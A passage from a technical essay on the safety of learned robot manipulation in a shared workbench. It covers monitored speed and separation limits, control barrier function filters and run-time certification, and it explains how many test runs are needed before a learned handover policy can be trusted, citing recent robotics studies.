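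Each limit provides a specific guarantee under specific conditions. A monitored speed limit caps the force of the first impact if the engineer used the right mass and body region. A position limit keeps the arm out of a space only if the engineer allows for braking. An arm moving at 0.35 m per second travels another 7 cm after crossing the limit, given the reaction time and braking rate assumed earlier for the separation distance, so the limit must be at least 7 cm from anything it protects. Separation monitoring stops the arm before a person reaches it if the sensor detects them and they move no faster than the engineer assumed.

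*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that stopping the arm after force monitoring detects a contact comes too late to reduce the first force peak much. It mainly shortens the pressing that follows. The robot therefore needs a speed limit to control the impact, as well as a force limit in case the arm keeps pushing.

### Why the limits stay outside the learned software

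The second premise fails if the policy can alter the limits or disable them. Engineers therefore keep safety functions separate from the software that plans the motion. These functions read their own measurements and can brake the arm whatever the policy commands.

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) explains why this separation has to be strict. If two programs share a processor without proper isolation, a fault in one can overwrite the other's memory or take up so much processor time that the other never runs. Without this isolation, a fault in the policy's software at the bench could disable the speed monitor, even if engineers had verified every line of the monitor's code.

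Another reason is that engineers can analyse a short program that compares a speed with a limit in ways they cannot analyse a large neural network. For the network, they depend much more on testing. Rushby writes that nobody can accurately measure the failure rate of software-intensive systems much below one in a thousand. An arm that passes parts all day would make a thousand handovers within days. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the same position for warehouse robots.

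Isolated programs can still affect each other through the machine they control. In Rushby's example, a jet engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while its thrust reverser doors are unlatched, because the extra thrust could blow them off. Nobody would discover this hazard by studying only the signals between the engine and reverser computers. At the bench, the policy cannot change the separation monitor's settings, but it can stretch the arm out, which may lengthen the braking distance beyond what those settings assume. So the engineer has to set the monitor for the longest braking distance anywhere in the envelope.

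Some developers use learning in the protective layer too. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026) installed a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line at the Korean company Neuromeka. The robot inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence and produced 108 motors. The developers used learned controllers only for the steps that needed them and ordinary programmed motions for the rest, which leaves less learned behaviour to worry about. A laser scanner monitored the surroundings, and a neural network estimated which parts of the space were occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when somebody entered an outer zone and stopped when they entered an inner one. The run shows that a robot can keep up production while slowing and stopping for people. It is weak evidence that the network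 is reliable, because one shift is far too short to reveal rare failures. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### What cautious limits cost

An envelope has to be safe for the most dangerous movement it allows, so it also slows down the safer ones. The last 30 cm above the bench take 3 seconds at 0.1 m per second, compared with less than 1 second at 0.35 m per second. A company that loses two seconds on every part will be tempted to raise the limits or shrink the slow zones.

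*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) measured this slowdown and reduced it. A UR5e arm put small items into four boxes while a person packed and inspected nearby, and the arm slowed down in steps as the person came closer. When the robot chose boxes at random, it ran at 60% of its normal speed on average and took 24.7 seconds per item. The researchers then recorded about 90 minutes of work and trained a network to predict how much the safety function would slow the robot for each possible choice. When the robot picked the box with the smallest predicted slowdown, the time per item fell by a quarter, to 18.6 seconds.

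The safety function did not change, so if the network predicted badly, the robot wasted time but still slowed down near the person. This answers the complaint about speed well, because a company can use learning to lose less time within the limits instead of loosening them. The approach depends on people working fairly repeatably, and each method ran for only about 25 minutes in this version of the test.

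### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter is more selective than a fixed limit, which treats every situation inside a zone alike. The filter checks each command from the policy, passes on the safe ones and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe command. Many filters use a control barrier function. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this idea with cars in mind.

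Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, and u the command. The state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes what happens without any command and g describes what the command adds. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

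dh/dt ≥ −γh

for a positive constant γ. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition therefore stays in safe states, a property called forward invariance. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

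minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a robot with several joints, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve in less than a millisecond.

Suppose the robot's gripper moves along a straight line towards a colleague. The distance between them is d, the command u is the gripper's speed towards the colleague, and the engineer wants at least 0.2 m to remain. Then h = d − 0.2. If the colleague stands still, the distance shrinks at speed u, so dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes

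u ≤ γ(d − 0.2)

If the colleague walks towards the arm at speed v, the distance shrinks at u + v, so the limit on u drops by v. The table shows the result for γ = 2 per second and a policy that always commands 0.5 m per second.

| Distance (m) | Filtered speed, colleague standing still (m/s) | Filtered speed, colleague walking closer at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
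| 0.6 | 0.5 | backs away at 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | backs away at 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | backs away at 1.6 |

While the colleague stands still, the filter changes nothing until the gripper is 0.45 m away, and then slows it smoothly to a stop. When the colleague walks in, the arm soon has to retreat fast to satisfy the filter. The arm may be unable to move that fast, or there may be a wall behind it. No command then satisfies both the barrier condition and the arm's limits, so the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check for such conflicts in advance, but its results apply to systems with linear equations, and a jointed arm's equations are not linear.

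The example also assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. To allow for braking, an engineer can define h as the smallest distance that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus the required minimum. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to separation monitoring, assuming a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m per second squared and a minimum distance of 0.25 m. With these values, an arm moving at 0.5 m per second must begin stopping when a person walking towards it at 1.6 m per second is about 0.94 m away.

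An ordinary separation monitor treats everyone as walking toward the arm at 1.6 m per second, even someone standing still. With the same values, it halts the arm whenever a person is within 0.49 m. Parma and colleagues' controller instead uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. In simulation, they ran each controller for 15,000 seconds against the same recording of a person's movements. The arm completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place route with the ordinary monitor and 789 with their controller, which also kept the arm close to its planned path. With their controller, the arm reached 93% of the points on the route. With a simpler barrier filter, which let the arm swerve freely, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

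The swerving also matters for the assessment, because a filter that steers the gripper away from one hand sends it along a path that the worker didn't demonstrate and the policy didn't generate. On that path, the gripper could press another hand against the fixture. Parma and colleagues warn that such detours can make the arm hit fixed equipment or can confuse the operator. An engineer who relies on a filter has to assess the movements it produces too, or restrict it to slowing the arm down.

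### When the model or the sensors are wrong

Parma and colleagues also tested their controller on a real UR10e arm with a camera tracking the person, and the mathematical guarantee did not always hold. At times the barrier value was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, which the theory rules out. The person had moved faster than the controller predicted, and the arm could not reverse in time. The researchers suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for such errors, but this would lose some of the speed they gained.

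The solver also failed to finish in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at the controller's rate of 500 cycles per second. When this happens, the arm repeats its previous command for 2 milliseconds, which is harmless if failures are isolated but not if they come in bursts.

A colleague's hand is harder for a robot to sense than a test object. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions (2026)* describes a filter with an extra margin for uncertainty. In the original run and three repetitions, a person steered a humanoid robot past a small box by remote control, and the filter prevented a collision each time. The robot located the box by its QR markers. A hand has no markers, may disappear behind the part and can change direction at any time. In the words of *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies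 Around Moving Hazards (2026)*, a geometric filter "is only as current as its hazard estimate". Other recent work avoids the problem. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching (2026)*, one filter for humanoids assumes that the shape of the surroundings is known, and another relies on a headset to locate obstacles.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. In simulations from *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets (2021)*, the pull towards the goal and the push away from an obstacle cancelled out, and the robot stopped in front of the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters (2025)* notes that a filtered system can also circle endlessly. A stuck arm doesn't hit anyone, but somebody will eventually reach in to free it, which has its own hazards.

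The laser scanner in front of the bench has a much simpler task than a barrier function, although engineers can argue that every safety function relies on a model and a sensor. The scanner only has to detect that something has entered a zone, while a barrier function needs the position, speed and sometimes acceleration of each body part. At the bench, the company could use a filter to improve the motion and keep simple monitored limits underneath it. An error in the filter would then delay the work or, at worst, lead to a contact within the limits.

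### Braking instead of swerving

Filters can cause a particular problem for policies learned from demonstrations. A filter that pushes the arm somewhere the worker never took it can set off the kind of drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this on a Franka arm. They trained a diffusion policy on 50 demonstrations of putting red blocks in a box, while a person took green blocks from the same table. With a barrier filter that steered the arm away from the person, the robot completed 43% of 30 runs. With their own filter, PACS, it completed 80%. PACS only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has already chosen, so the camera images and joint angles stay close to those in the demonstrations. The researchers also left speed out of the policy's inputs, because slowing the arm would otherwise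 produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

Before each short movement, PACS computes where the arm and the person could be during the movement and during an emergency stop after it, given limits on how fast people move. If the arm could hit the person too hard at any point, PACS carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments (2022)* explains why this is enough. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and makes a move only if a safe stop is available afterwards. From then on, it is always either making a checked move or able to make a checked stop.

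In tests that also included taking a block from a person's hand and bringing a fork to a printed face, the policies completed 79% of runs without the PACS filter and 80% with it. The robot violated the safety conditions 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. A violation was a moment when the robot could have hit a person too hard if that person had moved in the worst possible way, not necessarily a collision. Every unfiltered run contained such moments, including the successful ones, so task success is a poor measure of safety.

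The guarantee depends on assumptions that *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* sets out for a closely related filter. The errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm must have known bounds. No part of the body may approach the robot faster than 1.6 m per second, although ISO 13855 gives speeds of up to 2.0 m per second for a reaching hand. The person must not actively move into a harmful contact. The filter also needs a map of everything that could trap someone, so that it can distinguish free contacts from pinned ones, and moving the fixture makes that map wrong. The filter limits only the first impact, so if the arm stops with a hand underneath it, something else has to release the hand.

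### Building safety into the learning

Developers can also try to train a policy that needs less correction. *CBF-RL (2025)* filters a robot's actions during reinforcement learning and rewards it for staying safe. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter. *SAFTER (2026)* similarly trained mobile robots with a filter that checked whether the robot could still recover. It then tested the policies with the filter on and off, on maps like those used in training, and they still performed strongly without it. This kind of training is useful because the filter intervenes less often, but it guarantees nothing about situations outside the training, so it cannot replace the monitored limits.

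Learning can also help with hazards that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function (2025)* trained a filter on camera images and tested it on a Franka arm that had to lift a bag without spilling its contents. With a filter that stepped in only at the last moment, the robot finished safely in 38% of trials, partly because the filter sometimes stopped it from lifting the bag. The new filter raised this to 80%. The researchers also explain that earlier learned filters were inaccurate because they were trained on cautious movements and then used on a policy that moves differently. A learned filter can therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, just as a policy can.

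Someone still has to give such a filter examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021), a simulated robot learned a barrier function from successful and failed demonstrations, including some that ended in a collision. The method correctly marked an obstacle whose position the robot had not been given. At the bench, a failed demonstration would mean hitting a colleague, so the company would need a dummy hand or a simulation. The method also did not yet have formal guarantees.

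Some motion models have a proof built in. The movement primitive described earlier becomes a damped spring once its learned term has faded out. One can then define a quantity that behaves like the spring's energy:

V = ½ẏ² + ½(αβ/τ²)(g − y)²

Differentiating V and inserting the equation of motion gives dV/dt = −(α/τ)ẏ², which is never positive. V therefore never increases, so the arm settles at its goal and cannot oscillate ever more widely. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The proof guarantees where the movement ends but not that the path is clear, so the arm can still hit someone's forearm on the way to its goal.

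The proof also assumes that the equation stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of contact-rich tasks, explain that free motion, impact, sticking and sliding follow different equations, so a single Lyapunov or barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins or ends. In a handover, contact begins when the part reaches the colleague's hand. Zhang and colleagues describe energy tanks as a partial remedy. An energy tank gives the controller a limited store of energy that every push draws on, which limits how hard the arm can hit even if the contact model is wrong.

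### Certifying only what is about to happen

Rushby's 2007 paper, which is mainly about aircraft software, offers a more radical alternative, assurance at run time. Eder and colleagues took their suggestion from it, and PACS comes close to putting the idea into practice.

Rushby's argument begins with the assumptions that certifiers can foresee every dangerous circumstance and that the system is finished, both of which Eder and colleagues later questioned. But many systems get their final configuration only when somebody installs or starts them, and there may be too many possible configurations to check them all. If there were only one, certifiers would check it directly against the requirements. Rushby proposes automating this check and postponing it until the configuration is known, so that the computer has to examine only the configuration it is about to use.

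He also argues that such checks could be more credible than those made at design time. Designers have to consider all possible future states, whereas a check at run time needs to cover only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only a short way ahead. For a handover, a designer would have to consider every posture of the arm and the colleague, but PACS checks only where both could be during the next short movement and the stop that follows.

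The idea works only for checks that a computer can calculate. Somebody has to state the requirements formally, and engineers still have to establish beforehand that the models used in the check match how the real components behave. A requirement that the gripper stays below 0.1 m per second within 20 cm of the benchtop can be stated formally, but a requirement that the movement does not surprise the colleague cannot, and neither can the judgement that a remaining risk is acceptable. A neural network also has no usable model of its behaviour, so PACS checks the short movement that the network proposes instead of the network itself.

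A year later, Rushby (2008) was more cautious, writing in *Runtime Certification* that run-time methods should not replace assurance before deployment. Monitoring can guarantee only that something bad does not happen, not that something good eventually does. A monitor cannot check whether the robot will eventually release the part, but given a deadline, it can check that the gripper opens within one second of the colleague's pull.

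He also describes an incident in which checking the detailed requirements would not have helped. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost power because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup systems did not start because they required both computers to report a failure. The requirements were wrong, so software could satisfy them and still let the engines run out of fuel. Similarly, an arm can stay within every limit in its envelope while the limits are wrong for the job, for instance if somebody has moved the fixture into the fast zone.

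Rushby therefore wants safety arguments to list their assumptions, so that a computer can check some of them during operation. For the bench, the list would include the weight of the part, which a scale in the gripper could check, and the position of the fixture, which a camera could check.

### Hazards outside the limits

The weakest part of the envelope argument is its first premise, that every movement inside the envelope is safe. The limits cover only the hazards the engineer thought of. A robot could injure someone while obeying the speed limit, for example by carrying the 2 kg part at 0.35 m per second with a corner pointing forwards, or by closing its elbow against a shelf.

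A defender of fixed limits could reply that every risk assessment misses what nobody foresaw, and that an envelope at least reduces the number of possible surprises. Engineers can also add limits as they discover hazards. For example, they could restrict the range of the elbow joint and keep the gripper oriented so that edges face away from the colleague. Each new limit makes the first premise more plausible, but it also rules out more of the movements the company bought a learning robot to perform.

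Other hazards don't depend on the movement. One of the two arms on the motor line carried a soldering iron, and its tip stays hot when the arm is slowed to 70% of its speed. A part gripped near one end can slip and fall on someone's foot however slowly the arm moves. A company can reduce these hazards by design, for example with a guard around the iron or a gripper that fits the part in only one way. But an engineer has to notice the hazard first, and a safety function that monitors speed will not detect it.

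The right limits also depend on the workpiece. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites experiments in which ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when an edged or pointed object pressed on a trapped hand. In their handover test, Römer and colleagues allowed only 0.014 joules for a pinned hand. The bench robot, with an effective mass of 12 kg, reaches that energy at about 0.05 m per second, half the speed that the envelope permits near the benchtop. A filter enforces whatever threshold the engineer enters, even if it is wrong for the workpiece.

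### What each new task still needs

Under this approach, a new task still needs a check, but a much shorter one than a full assessment. If the robot has learned to take the same part from another tray, the engineer does not need to study the learned path for speed, reach or impact force, because the safety functions limit those. What needs checking is whether the premises still hold:

- whether the part, the gripper and the way the robot holds the part are the ones the engineer assessed, including sharp edges and heat
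- whether the bench, fixtures and shelves are still where the limits assume they are
- whether people do anything new near the arm, such as reaching in earlier, clearing a different kind of jam or standing on the other side
- whether the new task depends on an order of steps, a grip or a moment of release that no safety function monitors

Most of these questions concern the workplace, and somebody who knows the bench can answer them without examining the network. The questions about grip, order and release concern what the policy does inside the limits, so the engineer has to watch the robot perform the task more than once to answer them.

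## What can testing the learned behaviour show?

The rarer a dangerous movement is, the more runs the engineer has to watch to see it. Ten runs will probably be enough to spot a habit, such as carrying the part with a corner pointing forwards. But if the policy takes an unusual route in one handover out of ten on average, the engineer has a 35% chance of not seeing it in ten runs. The engineer needs to watch 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

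### Examining the motion the robot actually makes

The engineer starts the re-assessment by going through the old list of hazards again, with the learned motion in place of the demonstrated one. For the first runs, a dummy hand on a stand should take the colleague's place. The controller can record the joint angles, so the engineer can overlay many runs and look for places where the elbow, the gripper or the part comes close enough to the bench, the fixture or the shelf that it could trap a hand.

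The engineer should also cause problems on purpose, such as by laying the part crookedly in the tray, because ordinary runs may never trigger the robot's recovery movements. *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist's April 2026 announcement of a new model, describes several of these movements. If a washer slips in the gripper, the robot may put it down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slot to shift its grip, or use its other hand. It also reaches for falling objects. Generalist regards this improvisation as a strength but "at times a liability". At the bench, a robot that lunged after a dropped part would move into the space where the colleague bends down to pick it up.

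*ISO 10218-2* has a separate heading for validating contact forces and an annex on how to do it for force-limited applications. The measuring device used in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) contains a spring as stiff as ISO's model of a hand, under a layer of damping material. It measures forces up to 500 newtons with an error of at most 3 newtons.

The contacts themselves vary far more than that. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the force of a lasting contact averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, against a limit of 140. The readings depended partly on exactly when the robot carried out its stop command. If 44 newtons is the standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one contact in six exceeds the limit. An engineer should therefore repeat each measurement and compare the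 highest readings with the limit.

To check the stopping distance, the engineer triggers a protective stop with the part in the gripper at several points on the learned path, including where the arm moves fastest and where it reaches furthest. If the arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop from 0.5 m per second, instead of the 0.3 seconds assumed earlier, the required separation grows by about 9 cm.

Finally, the engineer varies the conditions, because a safety test has to cover the situations that will occur at work. Testing every combination of five tray positions, three orientations of the part and four colleagues who may reach with either hand takes 120 runs, even without repeats. Research benchmarks often keep the starting conditions the same, because a comparison between policies is fair only if all of them start from the same situation. In the real-robot tests of *RoboDojo* (2026), for example,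 staff lay a picture of the intended layout over the live camera image and put every object back in its place before each run.

### What clean runs can prove

Suppose that all the runs go well. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants the highest failure rate that would still produce such a series 5% of the time:

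(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower values than 3/n when n is small.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 handovers at that rate |
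|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A test of 300 handovers without a failure shows that the failure rate is below 1%, but not whether it is far lower.

Even this bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Three hundred handovers to one colleague on one afternoon are weak evidence of how the robot will behave with a left-handed colleague on the night shift. Retraining also produces a new policy, so the count of test runs starts again from zero.

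Safety functions must meet much stricter targets. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related controls, sorts them into performance levels. Level d, a common choice for robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure data, and use duplicate channels and self-tests so that a single fault does not disable the protection.

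That target applies to the speed monitor or the person detector, and to the policy only if the company relies on the policy to keep the arm away from people. In that case, at 100 handovers an hour, three million hours would be 300 million handovers. With conventional limits around it, the policy can fail once in a hundred handovers and still be acceptable, provided that the limits contain every kind of harmful failure.

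Test runs matter most for hazards that no safety function controls, such as a sharp corner or a poor grip. For these hazards, whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on how badly the failure could hurt someone and how often anyone is in the way. A part that slips could break a toe, for example, but only if someone's foot is under it.

### How often learned policies fail

Published success rates for learned policies range from almost zero to more than 99%, and much of the difference comes from which test is used. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) compares results up to 16 November 2026 and gives average success rates of 10.2%, 55.0% and 91.9% on three benchmarks.

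RoboDojo reports the lowest of these averages, from real-robot tests covering 18 tasks for two-armed robots. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 10 times. The best of ten policies succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 runs. It stacked bowls in 6 of 10 attempts but never inserted a charger. Expert operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the robots were physically capable of the tasks.

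Companies report much better results. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts on a Mercedes-Benz production line. In other tests it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. Generalist reports an average of 99% on several tasks, after about one hour of robot data for each. Its robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row. By the rule of three, these series would put the failure rates below about 0.17% and 3.5%. But the rule applies only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, which it is not when a company publishes its longest series.

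*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts the reliability of warehouse picking above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the report's main examples, works in a zone without people, so its record is good evidence about grasping but not about how a policy reacts when somebody reaches in.

Performance also falls when conditions change. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, one policy's success rate dropped from 53.9% to 34.3% when the testers varied conditions beyond those in its training. In RoboDojo's simulated generalization tests, the policy with the highest standard score fell from 22 points out of 100 to 1.6 when the backgrounds, lighting and objects changed. Robots can still cope with some unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*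 (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes new to them. But a test that always uses the same tray under the same lamp will overestimate how well a policy performs elsewhere.

None of these figures is an injury rate, because failing to insert a charger usually doesn't injure anyone. The engineer therefore has to define a dangerous run separately from a failed one, for example as any run in which the part travels corner first or the gripper releases the part before the colleague is holding it.

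### Getting more out of each trial

Real trials are slow, so researchers often run few of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that constraints on robot tests often limit them to between 10 and 60 trials. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that a success rate of about 50% measured over 10 trials is uncertain by 30 percentage points in either direction. Comparing an old policy with a retrained one takes even more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy.

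Measuring how well each run went, instead of only whether it succeeded, gives more information from the same trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes a method that stops testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient. To establish a difference between two policies, it needed 18 trials with graded scores and 80 with pass or fail. The engineer could record the gripper's lowest height above the benchtop in every run. If it varies between 11 and 13 cm, the arm has more room to spare than if it varies between 3 and 13 cm, even though the gripper didn't trap the dummy hand in either series. The recorded heights still do not rule out a rare movement of a different kind, such as a switch to another route.

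The engineer can also use the results so far to choose the conditions in which the next trial will reveal most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes this approach and compares it with random testing, using more than 700 real runs for each of three tasks. For the handover, the engineer might run more trials at a far corner of the tray after a few awkward grasps there. The rule of three does not apply directly to trials chosen this way, because they do not represent an ordinary working day.

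Long runs can reveal problems that separate trials miss. *Habilis-β* (2026) lets a robot repeat its task for an hour and counts how often somebody has to step in. If each handover leaves the tray slightly out of place, the twentieth may fail even though the first nineteen went well. Resetting the bench after every trial would keep these small errors from building up, so the test would not show the failure.

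### Simulating a person who tries to get hurt

Simulation allows thousands of runs without putting anyone at risk. The Bristol group around Kerstin Eder, whose 2014 paper raised the problem of learned tasks, soon applied it to a handover. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) uses a method from microchip design. A program generates many test situations, runs them in simulation and records how much of the system's possible behaviour they cover. The tester then adds tests for the parts they miss.

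The follow-up, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), generates an abstract sequence of events, then turns it into a simulated person's actions and signals from simulated sensors. It measures three kinds of coverage: how much of the code the tests executed, which requirements they checked and which combinations of circumstances occurred. Code coverage has little value for a neural network, which runs largely the same code whether the robot moves safely or not. Coverage of combinations remains useful because it can reveal, for example, that no test has combined a left-handed colleague with the furthest tray position.

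Formal verification goes further and examines every sequence of events that a mathematical model allows. In *Model-based Approach for the Automation and Acceleration of the CE-Conformity Process*, Siegert, Krispin and colleagues (2021) note that building such models takes much work and expertise, and that the results are only as complete as the model. For the handover, an engineer could prove that ordinary control code never opens the gripper before a sensor registers the colleague's pull, but the proof would not cover a path that a neural network generates.

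Siegert and colleagues propose a partly automated assessment for factory machines that companies rebuild often. A database stores approved configurations with their hazards and safeguards. When someone changes a machine, software looks for safeguards that the change removed and for known hazards in similar configurations. It then simulates the machine with a digital person who is "trying to get hurt" and calculates the forces of any collisions. The researchers state that this can show that a configuration is unsafe but cannot prove it safe, so a safety expert still makes the final check.

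In *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) propose a similar search to test a robot that learns from demonstrations to sort objects. The software would vary the lighting and the speeds of the person and the robot until the two came too close together. They do not report any results.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches simulated pick-and-place tasks for the conditions in which a robot starts to fail. It recommends objects lighter than 0.94 kg for the Franka arm it studied. That limit may not apply to another arm or policy, but it would be a good reason to test how well the real robot grips a 2 kg part.

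A simulator can make a learned behaviour look better or worse than it is. *MESA* (2026) found that its simulated tests ranked learning methods in broadly the same order as people who had watched real robots. But policies trained on real robots did too badly in the simulator to be ranked. This is a problem for the bench, where the worker teaches a real robot and the policy may depend on details of the camera images that the simulator does not reproduce.

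Real trials can correct for part of this error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to obtain a valid confidence interval. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, pairing real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if their results agree closely, but gives no reduction if the results are unrelated.

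### Measuring what people actually do

A simulated colleague makes only the mistakes that a developer or a search program has given it, so the RECOLL project's measurements of real mistakes are useful. The project's final report, *Safety of REconfigurable COLLaborative robots for flexible manufacturing systems* (Assuring Autonomy International Programme, 2020), describes a robot and an operator who loaded and unloaded metal parts together without a fence. The robot did not learn its movements, but the jobs changed often, which raised the same question of whether the original assessment still described the work.

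The researchers wrote down where the operator and the robot should be during each step. Two cameras then tracked the operator's head, elbows and hands, and software recorded when the operator was in an unexpected area and when they were less than 0.5 m from the robot. The researchers ran the first job, with eight small parts, 8 times and the second, with a single 15 kg part, 22 times.

Unexpected positions alone were of little use as a warning, because operators could come and go freely, in no regular pattern. When the researchers combined position with distance, one cycle of the first job and three of the second stood out. In one, the operator confirmed a step they had not finished, so the robot started too early. In two, the operator began while the robot was still moving, and in the fourth, the operator left by an unplanned route. All four incidents happened just before or after a step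 in which the operator and robot worked together. The software only flagged the unusual cycles, so the researchers had to replay the recordings to find the causes.

The most dangerous situations arose during and after error stops, when the robot might be standing still with a load where the operator could be. Cautious safety rules had triggered many of these stops in response to harmless movements. The report concludes that the rules had not excluded every hazard. In later guidance from the same project, *Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues write that the rules were so restrictive that the remaining hazards could not harm anyone. Thirty cycles are too few to settle this, because even if all of them ended without harm, the rule of three would allow harm in up to about 10% of cycles.

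An engineer who tests a learned handover should also interrupt it. The arm may stop halfway across the bench with the part in its gripper, and after the restart the policy has to continue from a position the worker never demonstrated.

### Can the teacher judge what the robot learned?

The worker who taught the handover can watch for odd behaviour, since they know the job and are already at the bench, but they may not know what the robot has learned. *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, describes the learned behaviour as a black box. A teacher without expert knowledge finds it hard to tell what the robot has learned from a demonstration, or how.

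One paper proposes an experiment in which people guide a robot arm by hand to place an object at a target and to push another onto a slide. One of two groups would receive an explanation of how the robot learns. The researchers would compare how well the groups teach and use questionnaires and eye tracking to estimate participants' mental effort. The paper contains only the plan, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how large the problem is.

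The planned robot learns with dynamic movement primitives, the method that can turn a 10 cm lift into a 30 cm one when the target moves by 4 cm. A worker who had watched the robot reach only the original target would have little reason to expect this. The explanation that Mehak and colleagues want to test might help, but their experiment is designed to test only whether it makes people better teachers. To test whether it also helps them judge safety, researchers could show teachers a series of learned motions, some of them hazardous, and count how many hazards they notice.

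Until somebody does, it seems sensible to rely on the teacher for what they know, such as where colleagues reach, which jams occur and whether a pause has disappeared. But they cannot see whether a contact would produce 130 or 170 newtons, and watching the robot succeed twenty times may make them too confident about the next thousand attempts.

### What a re-assessment costs

Teaching a robot a task is now quick. RoboDojo's 1,800 real demonstrations lasted about 18 hours in total, or one hour per task, and Generalist also reports about one hour of robot data per task. A worker may need only minutes to teach a simple handover by guiding the robot by hand.

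Testing the learned behaviour takes longer than teaching it. At 20 seconds each, 300 handovers take 100 minutes, even without resets. Hazard identification, force measurements, stopping tests and documentation take more time, so an hour of teaching could well require a day or more of assessment. That hardly matters for a task that will run for two years, but for a two-day batch the company would do better to let the worker pass the parts by hand.

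Siegert and colleagues expect risk assessment to become the bottleneck in factories that reconfigure their machines frequently. The machine may have to stand idle during the assessment, and its owner has to do work that safety experts would normally do while designing the machine. Their database reduces both the downtime and the work by reusing earlier assessments, at least where the new configuration resembles an old one.

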